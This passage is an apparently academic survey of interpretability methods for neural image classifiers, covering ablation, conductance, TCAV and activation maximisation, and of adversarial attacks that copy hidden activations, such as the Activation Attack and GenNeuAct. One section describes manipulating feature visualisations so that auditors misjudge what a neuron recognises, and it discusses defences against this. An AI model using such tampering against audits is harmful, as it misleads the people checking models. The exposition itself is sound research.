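A neuron can also be essential without separating the classes. Suppose one neuron outputs $a+b$, where $a$ is 0 or 1 depending on the class and $b$ is the brightness of the photograph. Brightness varies from 0 to 100 regardless of class. A second neuron outputs $b$, and the network subtracts it from the first. The second neuron's activation has the same density for both classes, but if we fixed it at 50, the network would do little better than guessing.

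*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) notes that "causal mediation analysis" is one name for methods that distinguish information a representation merely contains from information the model uses. The direct test of use is to change the activation, keep everything else fixed, and see what happens to the output.

### Deleting neurons

The simplest such test is ablation, which fixes a neuron's activation at a constant, usually zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether the neurons that best separate the classes matter most. They tested a small network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they deleted a whole channel at a time. (Researchers often use the word "unit"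 for either a neuron or a channel.)

They measured each unit's class selectivity as

$$s=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean over the other classes. The single neuron in the Iris network has means of about 0, 3 and 6, so its selectivity is $(6-1.5)/(6+1.5)=0.6$. Fixing it at zero would make the network assign every flower to the first species, and accuracy would fall from 97% to 33%.

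In the larger networks, a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explanations based on highly selective units may be misleading.

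Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of places, then deleted a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Here too, a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much deleting it reduced overall accuracy, but it was a good predictor of the largest loss of accuracy in any single class.

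The deletion hurt the classes one would expect, such as places with beds. This is better evidence than the size of the largest change, because the largest of 365 changes will look impressive even if a deletion only scatters errors at random. Zhou and colleagues also deleted the ten units that mattered most to each class, and accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 points on average, while deleting random units made almost no difference. So the network does use its selective units, each mainly for a few classes.

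Ablation can miss a unit that the network uses if another unit does the same job. Suppose a class score is $\min(h_a+h_b,1)$ and both activations are 1. Deleting either unit leaves the score at 1, while deleting both reduces it to 0. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warns that such redundancy can make single-unit ablations misleading. The paper also points out that deleting units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

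Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. According to the summary in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and learning it can make them worse. But a network that could have learned its task without selective units may still use the ones it has.

The result of an ablation also depends on the constant at which the units are fixed. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. An ablated unit still sends a value to the next layer, and some values disturb that layer more than others.

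### Scoring a neuron for one prediction

Accuracy over a dataset shows what a neuron does in general. To explain a single prediction, researchers use an attribution, a score for how much the neuron contributed to that prediction. The activation itself is a poor attribution because a ReLU activation is never negative, even when the neuron lowers the class score.

A common alternative multiplies the activation $a_j$ by the gradient of the class score $F$:

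$$\mathrm{GA}_j(x)=a_j(x)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}(x).$$

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation estimates how far the score would fall if the neuron were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation goes to zero, which is often untrue in a deep network.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance to deal with this problem. One picks a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from it to the real input $x$. The conductance of neuron $j$ is

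$$\mathrm{Cond}_j(x)=\sum_i (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

with both derivatives taken at $x'+\alpha(x-x')$. By the chain rule, $\sum_i(x_i-x_i')\,\partial a_j/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the activation changes along the path. So conductance takes each small change in the activation, multiplies it by the gradient at that moment, and adds up the results. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that it is equivalent to an existing method, path integrated gradients.

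For example, suppose a neuron outputs $a=2x$, the class score is $\min(a,1)$, and the input is $x=1$ with a baseline of 0. At this input, $a=2$ and the score has levelled off at 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is gradient times activation, although the score would be 0 without the neuron. On the first half of the path from the baseline to the input, $a$ and the score both rise from 0 to 1, which contributes 1 to the conductance. The second half contributes nothing, so the conductance is 1, which is the whole score.

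The table gives three more one-neuron cases, all with a baseline of zero. The first two are adapted from examples by Dhamdhere and colleagues, with small corrections.

| Class score | Activation $a$ | Gradient × activation | Conductance | Fall in score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(a,1)$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\max(a-1,0)$ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $-a$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $0\cdot a$ (unused) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

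Conductance matches deletion in these cases because each has only one neuron. The two methods can disagree when several neurons contribute to the same output. In the example with $h_a$ and $h_b$, if both rise together from 0 to 1, each gets a conductance of 0.5, although deleting either alone changes nothing. The conductances of a layer always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, so the method divides the whole change in output among the neurons.

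The division depends on the baseline. In the first row of the table, a baseline of $x'=0.5$ would start the path where the score has already reached 1, so the neuron's conductance would be 0. Conductance explains the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, so someone has to choose a baseline that makes this comparison meaningful.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested these scores on an Inception network with 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph and method, they deleted the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and compared each filter's score with the fall in the predicted class's logit. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for conductance, but only 0.07 for the activation alone, so how strongly a filter responded barely indicated how much the prediction depended on it.

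Gradient times activation won partly because deleting one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge. Conductance did well when they deleted several filters. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484, was enough to change the predicted label. This is good causal evidence that the network used those filters to classify those photographs.

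In another test, they trained new classifiers on small sets of filters that each method had picked as important for a group of classes. With five filters, the average accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation and 47% for raw activation. This test is weaker evidence of which filters the original network uses, because a filter can do well just by carrying information about the class. The copy $h_3$, for example, would make an excellent feature for a new classifier even though the original network doesn't use it.

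### The same function with different activations

A more basic objection is that the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of $h_1$ in the tiny network by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1. For the input (0.6, 0.5), $h_1$ rises from 0.1 to 1, but the logits stay the same for this and every other input.

*Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta, 2024) makes this point for neural networks in general. Infinitely many networks compute the same function with different activations, so a conclusion drawn from one network's activations may not hold for another that makes the same predictions. The paper proposes studying a matrix instead, with one row per class and one column per input coordinate, where the entries in each row add up to that class's logit.

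In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) adds a column for the biases to the matrix and shows that, for a ReLU network, the other entries are the gradient times the input. For the tiny network at (0.6, 0.5), the row for class 1 is (0.6, −0.5, 0), which adds up to the logit of 0.1, and the row for class 2 is all zeros. Rescaling $h_1$ changes neither row. Armenta proves that, except at a negligible set of inputs, two networks that compute the same function around an input have the same matrix there, even if their architectures differ.

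This is a serious problem for raw activations and the distances between them, but less so for the other measures. When rescaling multiplies an activation by 10, it divides the gradient by 10, so gradient times activation doesn't change, and neither does conductance. Selectivity is a ratio, so the factor cancels, and setting a neuron to zero has the same effect as before. Attribution is still somewhat arbitrary, because if a neuron were replaced with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, each copy would get half the attribution.

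The matrix avoids that problem by leaving out the hidden neurons, so it doesn't show what any of them contributed. It can also divide up the score in unhelpful ways. For the score $\min(2x,1)$ at $x=1$, the gradient is zero, so the matrix assigns the entire score to the bias column and none to the input. Armenta doesn't claim that the matrix gives better explanations, and reports that using it to find counterfactuals (changed inputs that would get a different label) failed in all 54 cases.

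### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Knowing that the network used unit 115 explains little until someone finds out what unit 115 responds to. Network dissection does this by comparing a unit's activations with images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, materials and objects. It marks the regions of each image where the unit is most active, $M_k(x)$, and compares them with the regions that show concept $c$, $L_c(x)$:

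$$\mathrm{IoU}(k,c)=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

If the unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the concept covers 150 and they share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, count a unit as a concept detector if its best score is above 0.04. Two regions of equal size pass that threshold if they share 8% of their area, so a unit labelled a "lamp detector" can have regions that overlap only slightly with lamps.

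Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, starts from a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes. The user collects images with and without stripes and trains a linear probe to tell their layer representations apart. The probe's weight vector, $v$, is the concept activation vector. TCAV then asks whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score:

$$S(x)=\nabla_{f_l}F(x)\cdot v.$$

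The TCAV score is the share of images in a class, say zebras, for which $S$ is positive.

The gradient depends on how the network computes its output, so TCAV tests more than whether the layer contains information about stripes. But the direction $v$ is still chosen only to separate examples of the concept from other examples. In the tiny network with the unused copy, the gradient of the first logit with respect to $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$ is (1, 0, 0) whenever $h_1$ is active. A probe for the concept "the first number is larger" could put all its weight on $h_1$, which gives $S=1$, or on $h_3$, which gives $S=0$. The two probes are equally accurate but lead to opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

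*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* calls this kind of sensitivity correlational and contrasts it with the causal concept effect, which is the change in the prediction when the concept itself changes. For zebras, measuring that effect would mean removing the stripes from the photograph and checking whether the network still predicted "zebra".

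*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) observes that most descriptions of neurons are input-based, meaning they are intended to identify which inputs activate a neuron. Even a perfect description of this kind doesn't explain how the neuron affects the prediction.

*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to describe neurons, then checks each description by having an image generator remove the named object from a photograph and leave the rest of the scene alone. In the ResNet-50 examples shown, removing the object, such as a barometer, lowered the neuron's activation. This is causal evidence that the object raises the neuron's activation, but it doesn't test whether the neuron affects the prediction. The edits also sometimes leave the object in place or add artefacts, which makes a failed test hard to interpret.

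*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) trains a second network to mask the irrelevant pixels of an image by matching activations, and describes the resulting explanations as faithful. But matching activations is a good test of relevance only if the match concentrates on activations that affect the output. Otherwise the mask will also preserve pixels that matter only to neurons like $h_3$.

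### Pictures of what a neuron prefers

Activation maximisation produces an input from scratch. It keeps the weights fixed and searches for

$$\hat x=\arg\max_x a_j(x),$$

usually by starting from random noise and following the gradient. The method is close to an adversarial attack, with a neuron's activation in place of the loss. For $h_1$ in the tiny network, with inputs between 0 and 1, it finds (1, 0). This correctly suggests that the neuron responds when the first number is larger than the second. But if the numbers in real inputs always lie exactly 0.1 apart, as in an earlier example, (1, 0) looks nothing like a real input.

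In image and sound classifiers, the method often produces adversarial examples that say little about how the model handles real inputs, as Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out. Their remedy is to search only among the outputs of a generator $G$, a second network that has learned to turn random numbers $z$ into realistic data:

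$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\; a_j(G(z))+\lambda\log p(z).$$

The last term favours values of $z$ that are common under the generator's own noise distribution, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

They tested this on a classifier that detects singing in music. Out of 27 settings, they chose the one whose generated examples had activations most like the 50 highest from real excerpts. The worst setting produced activations of up to 78 and sounds with peak energies about ten times those of real recordings. A very high activation can therefore be a sign that the search has gone wrong.

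Someone who controls a model may also be able to deliberately change what activation maximisation finds, with little effect on ordinary inputs, because the search can move far from real data. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) demonstrates this on a ResNet-50. The neuron for "wolf spider" produced pictures resembling a Dalmatian, while the network kept a test accuracy of 75.13%. An auditor who relied on the pictures would misjudge what the neuron recognises.

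One reply is that the manipulation requires changing the model, so it gives auditors no reason to distrust pictures of models they trained themselves. If someone else trained the model, an auditor can look at the real images that activate the neuron most, as Zhou and colleagues did. If the neuron still recognises wolf spiders, those images should contain spiders even if the synthetic picture shows a dog. A generator like the one Mishra and colleagues used would also keep the search closer to real data, but this is only a partial answer because they designed theirs to prevent unrealistic examples and didn't test it on tampered models.

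### Attacks used as explanations

An adversarial attack changes a prediction on purpose, so it might reveal what the prediction depended on. Xu and colleagues began with the perturbation itself. They divided adversarial ImageNet images into small square regions, removed the perturbation $\delta_i$ from one region at a time, and measured the effect on the logits of the true class $t_0$ and the attacker's target class $t$:

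$$d_{0,i}=z_{t_0}(x'-\delta_i)-z_{t_0}(x'),\qquad d_{t,i}=z_t(x')-z_t(x'-\delta_i).$$

Here $x'$ is the adversarial image, $d_{0,i}$ measures how much the region's perturbation suppresses the true class, and $d_{t,i}$ measures how much it promotes the target class. Xu and colleagues raise any value below a small positive threshold to that threshold, so that the ratio $r_i=\log_2(d_{t,i}/d_{0,i})$ is always defined. If removing one region's perturbation raises the true logit by 1 and lowers the target logit by 4, then $r_i=2$. They call a region promotion-dominated if $r_i$ is above 1, suppression-dominated if it is below −1, and balanced otherwise.

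They found all three kinds. In an attack that turned a badger into a computer, most of the perturbation promoted "computer". This is causal evidence, because they changed part of the input and ran the network again. But the evidence is about pixels, and removing one region at a time can miss regions that duplicate each other's effect.

One study's evidence about hidden units is mostly correlational. The researchers attacked a ResNet-152 and used network dissection to compare its units before and after the attack. The units whose active regions changed most tended to match human concepts better than randomly chosen units did. When an attack turned a table lamp into a couch, a lamp unit in a late layer became less active and a sofa unit became more active. These changes fit the new label, but they don't show that the units caused it.

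Xu and colleagues switched off ten units in the last convolutional layer that were both sensitive to attack and easy to interpret. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 60.1%, compared with 40.5% when they switched off ten random units and 41.7% when they left the network alone. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.2% to 75.9%. The selected units therefore mattered more to the attack than random ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was because of what they represent or because of their sensitivity. With the selected units off, a 100-step attack still reduced accuracy to 33.6%, so the attack didn't depend on those units alone.

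In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021) tried to find where in the network an attack takes effect. They reduced each layer's representation of an image to a single number, chosen so that similar representations get nearby numbers. An image's numbers, plotted layer by layer, form a line that the user can compare with the lines of ordinary images.

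Cantareira and colleagues tried this on a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST. A PGD attack had cut the network's accuracy from 99% to 1.6%. One altered 0, which the network now labelled 9, stayed close to its original through the second layer, then moved away and joined the 9s. A larger network, MobileNet V2, labelled an altered panda as a kelpie, a breed of dog, and there the lines split in a late block of layers. They saw such a "diverging point" in every experiment. We should expect some split whenever an attack succeeds, since the two images must end up with different outputs, so the location of the split is more informative than its presence.

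Activation profiles show only correlation. In the MNIST example, four units in the third layer changed in the way that distinguishes 9s from 0s, but several others changed substantially with no apparent effect on the choice between the two. Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge that the units with the largest differences may not be responsible for the classification. A causal test would restore the original activations in a few chosen units and rerun the remaining layers. Restoring a whole layer through which all the information passes would be uninformative, because every later layer would then match the original image's activations.

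Jalwana and colleagues turned the attack itself into a way of drawing what a class looks like to the network. For *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020), they searched for one perturbation $p$ that would push many different images into the same class:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[P(\text{target class}\mid x+p)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert p\rVert_2\le\eta.$$

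A perturbation that works on 256 random photographs can't just exploit a quirk of one image, so it has to rely on something more general about the classifier. The search continued until the average probability of the target class reached 0.8. At intervals, the researchers also fed the perturbation through the network's convolutional layers, averaged the activations of the last one, and kept only the regions with high activity.

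The resulting patterns often resembled the target class. Perturbations for "nail" and "centipede" on VGG-16 contained recognisable shapes, even though the researchers had left images of the target class out of the sample. Similar patterns appeared for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2. A later paper, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021), presents this method alongside a similar attack meant to fool classifiers. The fooling version uses images from a single class and is designed to avoid affecting other classes, while the explaining version has neither restriction.

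Jalwana and colleagues argue that the patterns weaken the view that classifiers rely on features which make no sense to people. Their evidence, mainly a set of example pictures, supports the narrower causal claim that adding a centipede-like pattern to a photograph is enough to make the network favour the centipede class. The noise-like perturbations of ordinary attacks are also enough. The experiment doesn't show which kind of feature the network uses to recognise a real centipede, or which hidden neurons produce the effect. The filtering step doesn't identify those neurons either, because it selects regions by how active they are, a measure that had a correlation of 0.07 with the effect of deleting a filter.

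## Making an input's activations resemble another class

Ablation changes activations directly, which requires control over the network while it runs, but an attacker usually controls only the input. Imitation instead changes the input slightly so that its hidden activations resemble those of another class. If the resemblance is close enough, the later layers should classify the input as a member of that class.

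The attacker can either copy the layer representation of one image from the other class, or estimate how activations are distributed over the whole class and move the input's activations towards values that favour that class.

If an input's activations at one layer exactly match those of an image from another class, and all the information passes through that layer, the classifier gives both the same output because the later layers compute the same values. An approximate match doesn't guarantee the same classification, since the later layers may amplify the remaining difference.

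In the tiny network, suppose the attacker starts from (0.6, 0.5), whose representation is (0.1, 0), and wants to match the representation of (0.50, 0.52), which is (0, 0.02). The squared distance to minimise is $h_1^2+(h_2-0.02)^2$. At the start, $h_2$ is on the flat part of its ReLU, so the gradient comes only from $h_1$, and descending it moves $x_1$ and $x_2$ towards each other. Three steps of 0.02 that use only the gradient's signs take $x_1-x_2$ from 0.1 to 0.06, 0.02 and −0.02. The input is then (0.54, 0.56), and its representation matches the target exactly.

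Very small steps proportional to the gradient would fail here because the gradient shrinks along with $h_1$. The input would approach the point where $x_1=x_2$ but never cross it. An activation-level objective can therefore succeed or fail depending on the optimiser.

### Copying a single image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, call the image to be copied the guide. The name is convenient, since "target" already refers to both a model and a class. For a source image $x$, a guide $x_g$ and a layer $l$, they look for

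$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert f_l(x')-f_l(x_g)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty<\epsilon.$$

They usually allowed each pixel to change by up to 10 on the 0–255 scale. Their main network was Caffenet, a convolutional ImageNet classifier whose last hidden layer has 4,096 neurons.

Although the objective doesn't include labels, the networks gave nearly all the copies the guide's label. In a test on 100 random pairs of images, Caffenet gave 95% of the copies the guide's label and none the source's. Other networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, gave the guide's label to between 97% and 100% of the copies.

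To measure how good a copy was, Sabour and colleagues divided its distance from the guide by the source's distance from the guide, so that 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no progress. In Caffenet's last hidden layer, the average ratio was 0.32 with a budget of 5 and 0.12 with a budget of 10. Representations near the input are harder to copy. In the second convolutional layer, the average ratio was still 0.66 with a budget of 10 and reached 0.50 only with a budget of 20.

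Much of the attacker's freedom to copy a guide's activations must come from the network's architecture, because copying also works on untrained networks, which have no learned classes to imitate. In a Caffenet with random orthonormal weights, the ratio in the last hidden layer was again 0.12 with a budget of 10. With ordinary random weights, it was 0.26.

The number of pixels may help the attacker, since Caffenet takes 154,587 input values and the attacker has only 4,096 activations to match. But these counts don't fully explain how close the attack gets to the guide, because it got closer in the third convolutional layer, with 64,896 activations, than in an earlier layer with 43,264.

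The results also fit poorly with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, which attributes them to the near-linear behaviour of networks. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and optimised the copy on that. The resulting images closed no more than 20% of the distance to the guide, while the full method closed at least half of it in every layer from the second convolutional layer up. These figures depend on the budget, which Sabour and colleagues raised for the lower layers. A network's linear behaviour near the source may explain how a label changes, but it doesn't seem to explain how an image of a car can produce nearly the same activations as an image of a dog.

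On low-resolution images and handwritten characters, the method sometimes needed such large changes to the image that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed on the last hidden layer of a Caffenet fine-tuned on a narrower set of photographs.

### Whether the copied activations look natural

Sabour and colleagues also claim that the copied representations are hard to tell from those of ordinary images. They checked this in three ways.

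They first compared each copy's nearest neighbours with the guide's. On Caffenet, the three training images with the closest representations were the same as the guide's for 71% of the copies, and at least two of the three were the same for 95%. On the other networks, all three matched for between 72% and 91% of the copies.

Next they tested whether a copy lies in a direction in which real images vary. They fitted a Gaussian to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours using probabilistic principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the neighbours vary most and treats variation in all other directions as noise. They then centred the Gaussian on the guide and compared the copy's likelihood with those of the five remaining neighbours and of ten neighbours farther away.

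The last check avoids the assumption that the neighbours form a Gaussian. For a point $z$ near the guide's representation $g$, and $k=15$ reference neighbours $r_i$, they computed the average cosine

$$\Omega(z,g)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\langle r_i-z,\ r_i-g\rangle}{\lVert r_i-z\rVert\,\lVert r_i-g\rVert}.$$

The score is high when the neighbours lie in similar directions from $z$ and from $g$. By both measures, the copies looked like ordinary neighbours of the guide.

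Points close to the guide tend to score well on all three checks. A perfect copy would share all the guide's neighbours, match its likelihood and score $\Omega=1$, however strange the image that produced it. The copies were often closer to the guide than any real image was, so their good scores partly result from the objective. The Gaussian check is the strictest, because even a small step in a direction along which real images never vary would lower the likelihood sharply.

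Sabour and colleagues also made ordinary adversarial examples, which aimed only at a wrong label, and the Gaussian around the nearest real image described these poorly. Of the neurons in the last hidden layer that were active for either the source or the altered image, 39% were active for both after an ordinary attack, compared with 12% after an attack that copied another image's activations. An ordinary attack can stop once the label changes, whereas copying has to replace most of the original activation pattern.

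### The Activation Attack

Copies transferred poorly as targeted attacks. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of them, but usually not as the guide's class. In 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues redesigned imitation for unseen models and called the result the Activation Attack. Its loss is nearly the same,

$$J_{AA}(x_g,x')=\lVert f_l(x_g)-f_l(x')\rVert_2,$$

and the attack lowers it by the momentum method MI-FGSM, with $\mu=1$ and ten steps of $\epsilon/10$. For each source image, they picked a target class at random. From a small library of images in that class, they chose as the guide the one whose activations were furthest from the source's.

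The attack depends on three assumptions. The first is that small changes to the pixels can move the representation into the other class's region, and that this changes the label. The second is that the surrogate and the target model have learned similar features, so that disturbing a feature in one disturbs it in the other. The third is that the classes lie in similar directions in the two models' representations. Otherwise, a step towards "plane" in the surrogate could be a step towards "ship" in the target.

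The table shows results with $\epsilon=0.07$, or about 18 on the 0–255 scale, and ResNet-50 is always the target model. "Momentum", the strongest of three baselines, is targeted MI-FGSM on the output loss. The figures for the surrogates themselves come from the *Supplemental Material* by Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues.

| Data and surrogate | Attack | Wrong label, target model (%) | Chosen label, target model (%) | Chosen label, surrogate (%) |
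|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Momentum | 84.12 | 42.53 | 99.05 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack | 91.49 | 75.13 | 99.76 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Momentum | 76.19 | 37.72 | 91.41 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Activation Attack | 80.81 | 55.64 | 99.31 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Momentum | 47.75 | 2.25 | 99.99 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Activation Attack | 80.58 | 2.57 | 20.08 |

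With DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the Activation Attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to about that of random guessing (the paper's text gives an error of 91.42%). The gain in targeted success was larger, at 32.6 percentage points. Both attacks used momentum and the same budget, so the comparison is good evidence that the change of objective caused the improvement.

On ImageNet the targeted attack practically failed. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the decision boundaries of ImageNet models, which are less accurate than their CIFAR-10 models and, they argue, have less similar boundaries. That explanation fits the momentum attack, which reached the chosen class 99.99% of the time on the surrogate but only 2.25% on the target model. It fits the Activation Attack less well, because that attack reached the chosen class only 20.08% of the time even on the surrogate, where no transfer is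 involved.

Another explanation, given in the supplement, is that the attack moves towards a single guide example and relies on the region around it belonging to the right class. ImageNet has a thousand classes and a larger representation, so after ten steps the attack may end "close" to the guide but still on the wrong side of a class boundary.

Copying one image's activations can still work on ImageNet. Sabour and colleagues got the guide's label 95% of the time with a smaller budget. They worked on the last hidden layer and ran up to 500 iterations in some tests. The Activation Attack worked best on ImageNet at a middle layer, and its guides were deliberately distant. Any of these differences could explain the gap, but neither paper tests them separately.

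On ImageNet, 8.63% of the Activation Attack's examples that reached the chosen class on the surrogate also reached it on ResNet-50, compared with 2.25% for the momentum attack. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the Activation Attack succeeded on the surrogate for only a fifth of the images, and those may have been the easy ones.

### Class separation and the choice of layer

The table gives figures for the best layer. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked from 23 layers of DenseNet-121 and 15 of VGG19, counting the logits as the last layer of each. On CIFAR-10, the best layer was the one just before the logits in DenseNet-121 and a middle layer in VGG19. Matching the guide's logits in the same way did worse, so the advantage doesn't come only from using a distance as the objective.

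The best layer depended on the surrogate but hardly at all on the target model. An attacker can therefore find a good layer by attacking one of their own models, then use that layer against a model they can't inspect.

On CIFAR-10, the best layers were those where the angles between representations separated the classes well. This makes sense because, if classes overlap in a layer, moving an input towards one image of a class may not move it towards the class as a whole. On ImageNet, no layer of DenseNet-121 separated the classes well, and targeted success was poor.

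However, the layer with the widest separation wasn't always the best one to attack. Attacks on good layers also tended to produce images that were closer to the original overall but further from it along the two directions in which the data vary most. Inkawhich and colleagues say that none of these results is "absolutely conclusive".

They also tried choosing a layer by these signs alone. On SVHN, they ran the attack only on the surrogate, DenseNet-121, and chose layer 17 before testing transfer to any other model. Averaged over five target models, the attack using that layer beat the momentum attack by 10.33 percentage points in targeted success. So the signs can lead to a useful layer, but the experiment can't show that separation was the reason, because they didn't test transfer from poorly separated layers on SVHN.

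### From one image to a whole class

If a single guide is a poor stand-in for its class, an obvious remedy is to imitate the class as a whole. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, did this with the Feature Distribution Attack. For a chosen layer and class, they trained a small network $g_{l,c}$, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, to estimate the probability that a representation belongs to class $c$. The attack then looks for

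$$\max_{\delta}\ g_{l,c}\big(f_l(x+\delta)\big)$$

within the budget. There is no guide image, and the surrogate's own output plays no part.

This did far better on ImageNet. With a budget of 16/255, DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target model, targeted success was 18.1%, compared with 2.2% for the momentum attack on the output loss. Adding a term that pushes the activations away from their original values raised the 18.1% to 30.9%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG19 as the target model, targeted success was 6.9% without the added term and 15.9% with it, compared with 1.3% for the momentum attack. In a smaller test with ten classes, every version of the attack also had higher targeted success than the Activation Attack.

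The experiments also show that an image can resemble the chosen class in one layer without being classified as that class. When attacks targeted early layers, the resemblance faded in deeper layers and the images often got some other wrong label. Attacks worked best on layers just before the small networks' estimates began to agree closely with the surrogate's output. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that these layers have already formed the concepts of the classes, and that later layers adapt those concepts to the particular model.

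They again found a link with class separation, which they measured this time by how many more attack steps an image needed to look like another class than to look like its own. VGG19 had much less separation than the other two networks and was the worst surrogate, with an average targeted success rate of 2.3% from its best layer, compared with 34% for DenseNet-121 and 18% for ResNet-50. With only three networks, some other difference between them could be responsible.

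Later work built on this idea. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) also requires the surrogate to output the chosen class. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trains a generator to make altered images match the distribution of target-class images, on the grounds that class boundaries differ between models.

### GenNeuAct

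Van der Blij designed GenNeuAct for a different situation, in which the attacker can inspect the model under attack. It uses the class densities of single neurons, which it combines across all the hidden layers by the naive Bayes formula into a probability for each class. If $y$ is the true class, the attack tries to raise

$$L(x)=\max_{c\neq y}P(c\mid a_1,\dots,a_m)-P(y\mid a_1,\dots,a_m).$$

This quantity has the same form as the logit gap in the Carlini–Wagner attack, but uses probabilities estimated from hidden activations instead of logits. It ranges from −1, when all the estimated probability is on the true class, to 1, when it is all on a single wrong class.

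In the simplified Iris example, the densities are centred on 3 for the second species and 6 for the third. The attacker has a flower of the third species (van der Blij's class 2) with an activation of 5. As before, the estimated probabilities are 0.18 for the second species and 0.82 for the third, so the loss is $0.18-0.82=-0.64$. If a small change to the flower's measurements lowers the activation to 4, the two probabilities swap and the loss becomes $0.82-0.18=+0.64$.

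The positive loss does not guarantee that the label has changed, because the loss crosses zero at 4.5, halfway between the two centres, while the network's decision boundary depends on its output weights. If that boundary were at 3.8, the flower would keep its label.

With several neurons, the estimate can fail to distinguish the classes. In the earlier example, where the difference between two neurons gives the class, neither neuron's density differs noticeably between the classes, so GenNeuAct would have almost no signal to use. An attack on the output loss would find the right direction immediately.

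The loss also doesn't require the final activations to be typical of the wrong class. It can be close to 1 at a value that almost no real input would produce, as the class estimate is for the Iris activation of 12. The Feature Distribution Attack has the same weakness, because its small networks also estimate which class best fits a representation, not how common that representation is. An attack that copies a real guide's activations at least aims for a representation that a real input produced.

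### The genetic search

GenNeuAct doesn't use gradients. It raises the loss with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small population of altered inputs and repeatedly breeds new ones from the best. Van der Blij used a population of six and ran it for 100 generations. Each generation works as follows:

1. Run every candidate through the network and compute its loss from the activations.
2. Keep the two candidates with the highest loss as parents.
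3. Create offspring by blending the parents. If they have values $p$ and $q$ for some coordinate, the offspring's value is random within an interval that extends beyond both by $0.366\,|p-q|$. For 0.50 and 0.54, the interval is about 0.485 to 0.555.
4. Give each coordinate of the offspring a 10% chance of mutation, which adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Both parents survive, leaving room for four offspring in each generation, so a full run tries about 400 candidates. Random steps can move the search past a point where a gradient method would get stuck, but they can also move it back across the class boundary, so the algorithm records its successes.

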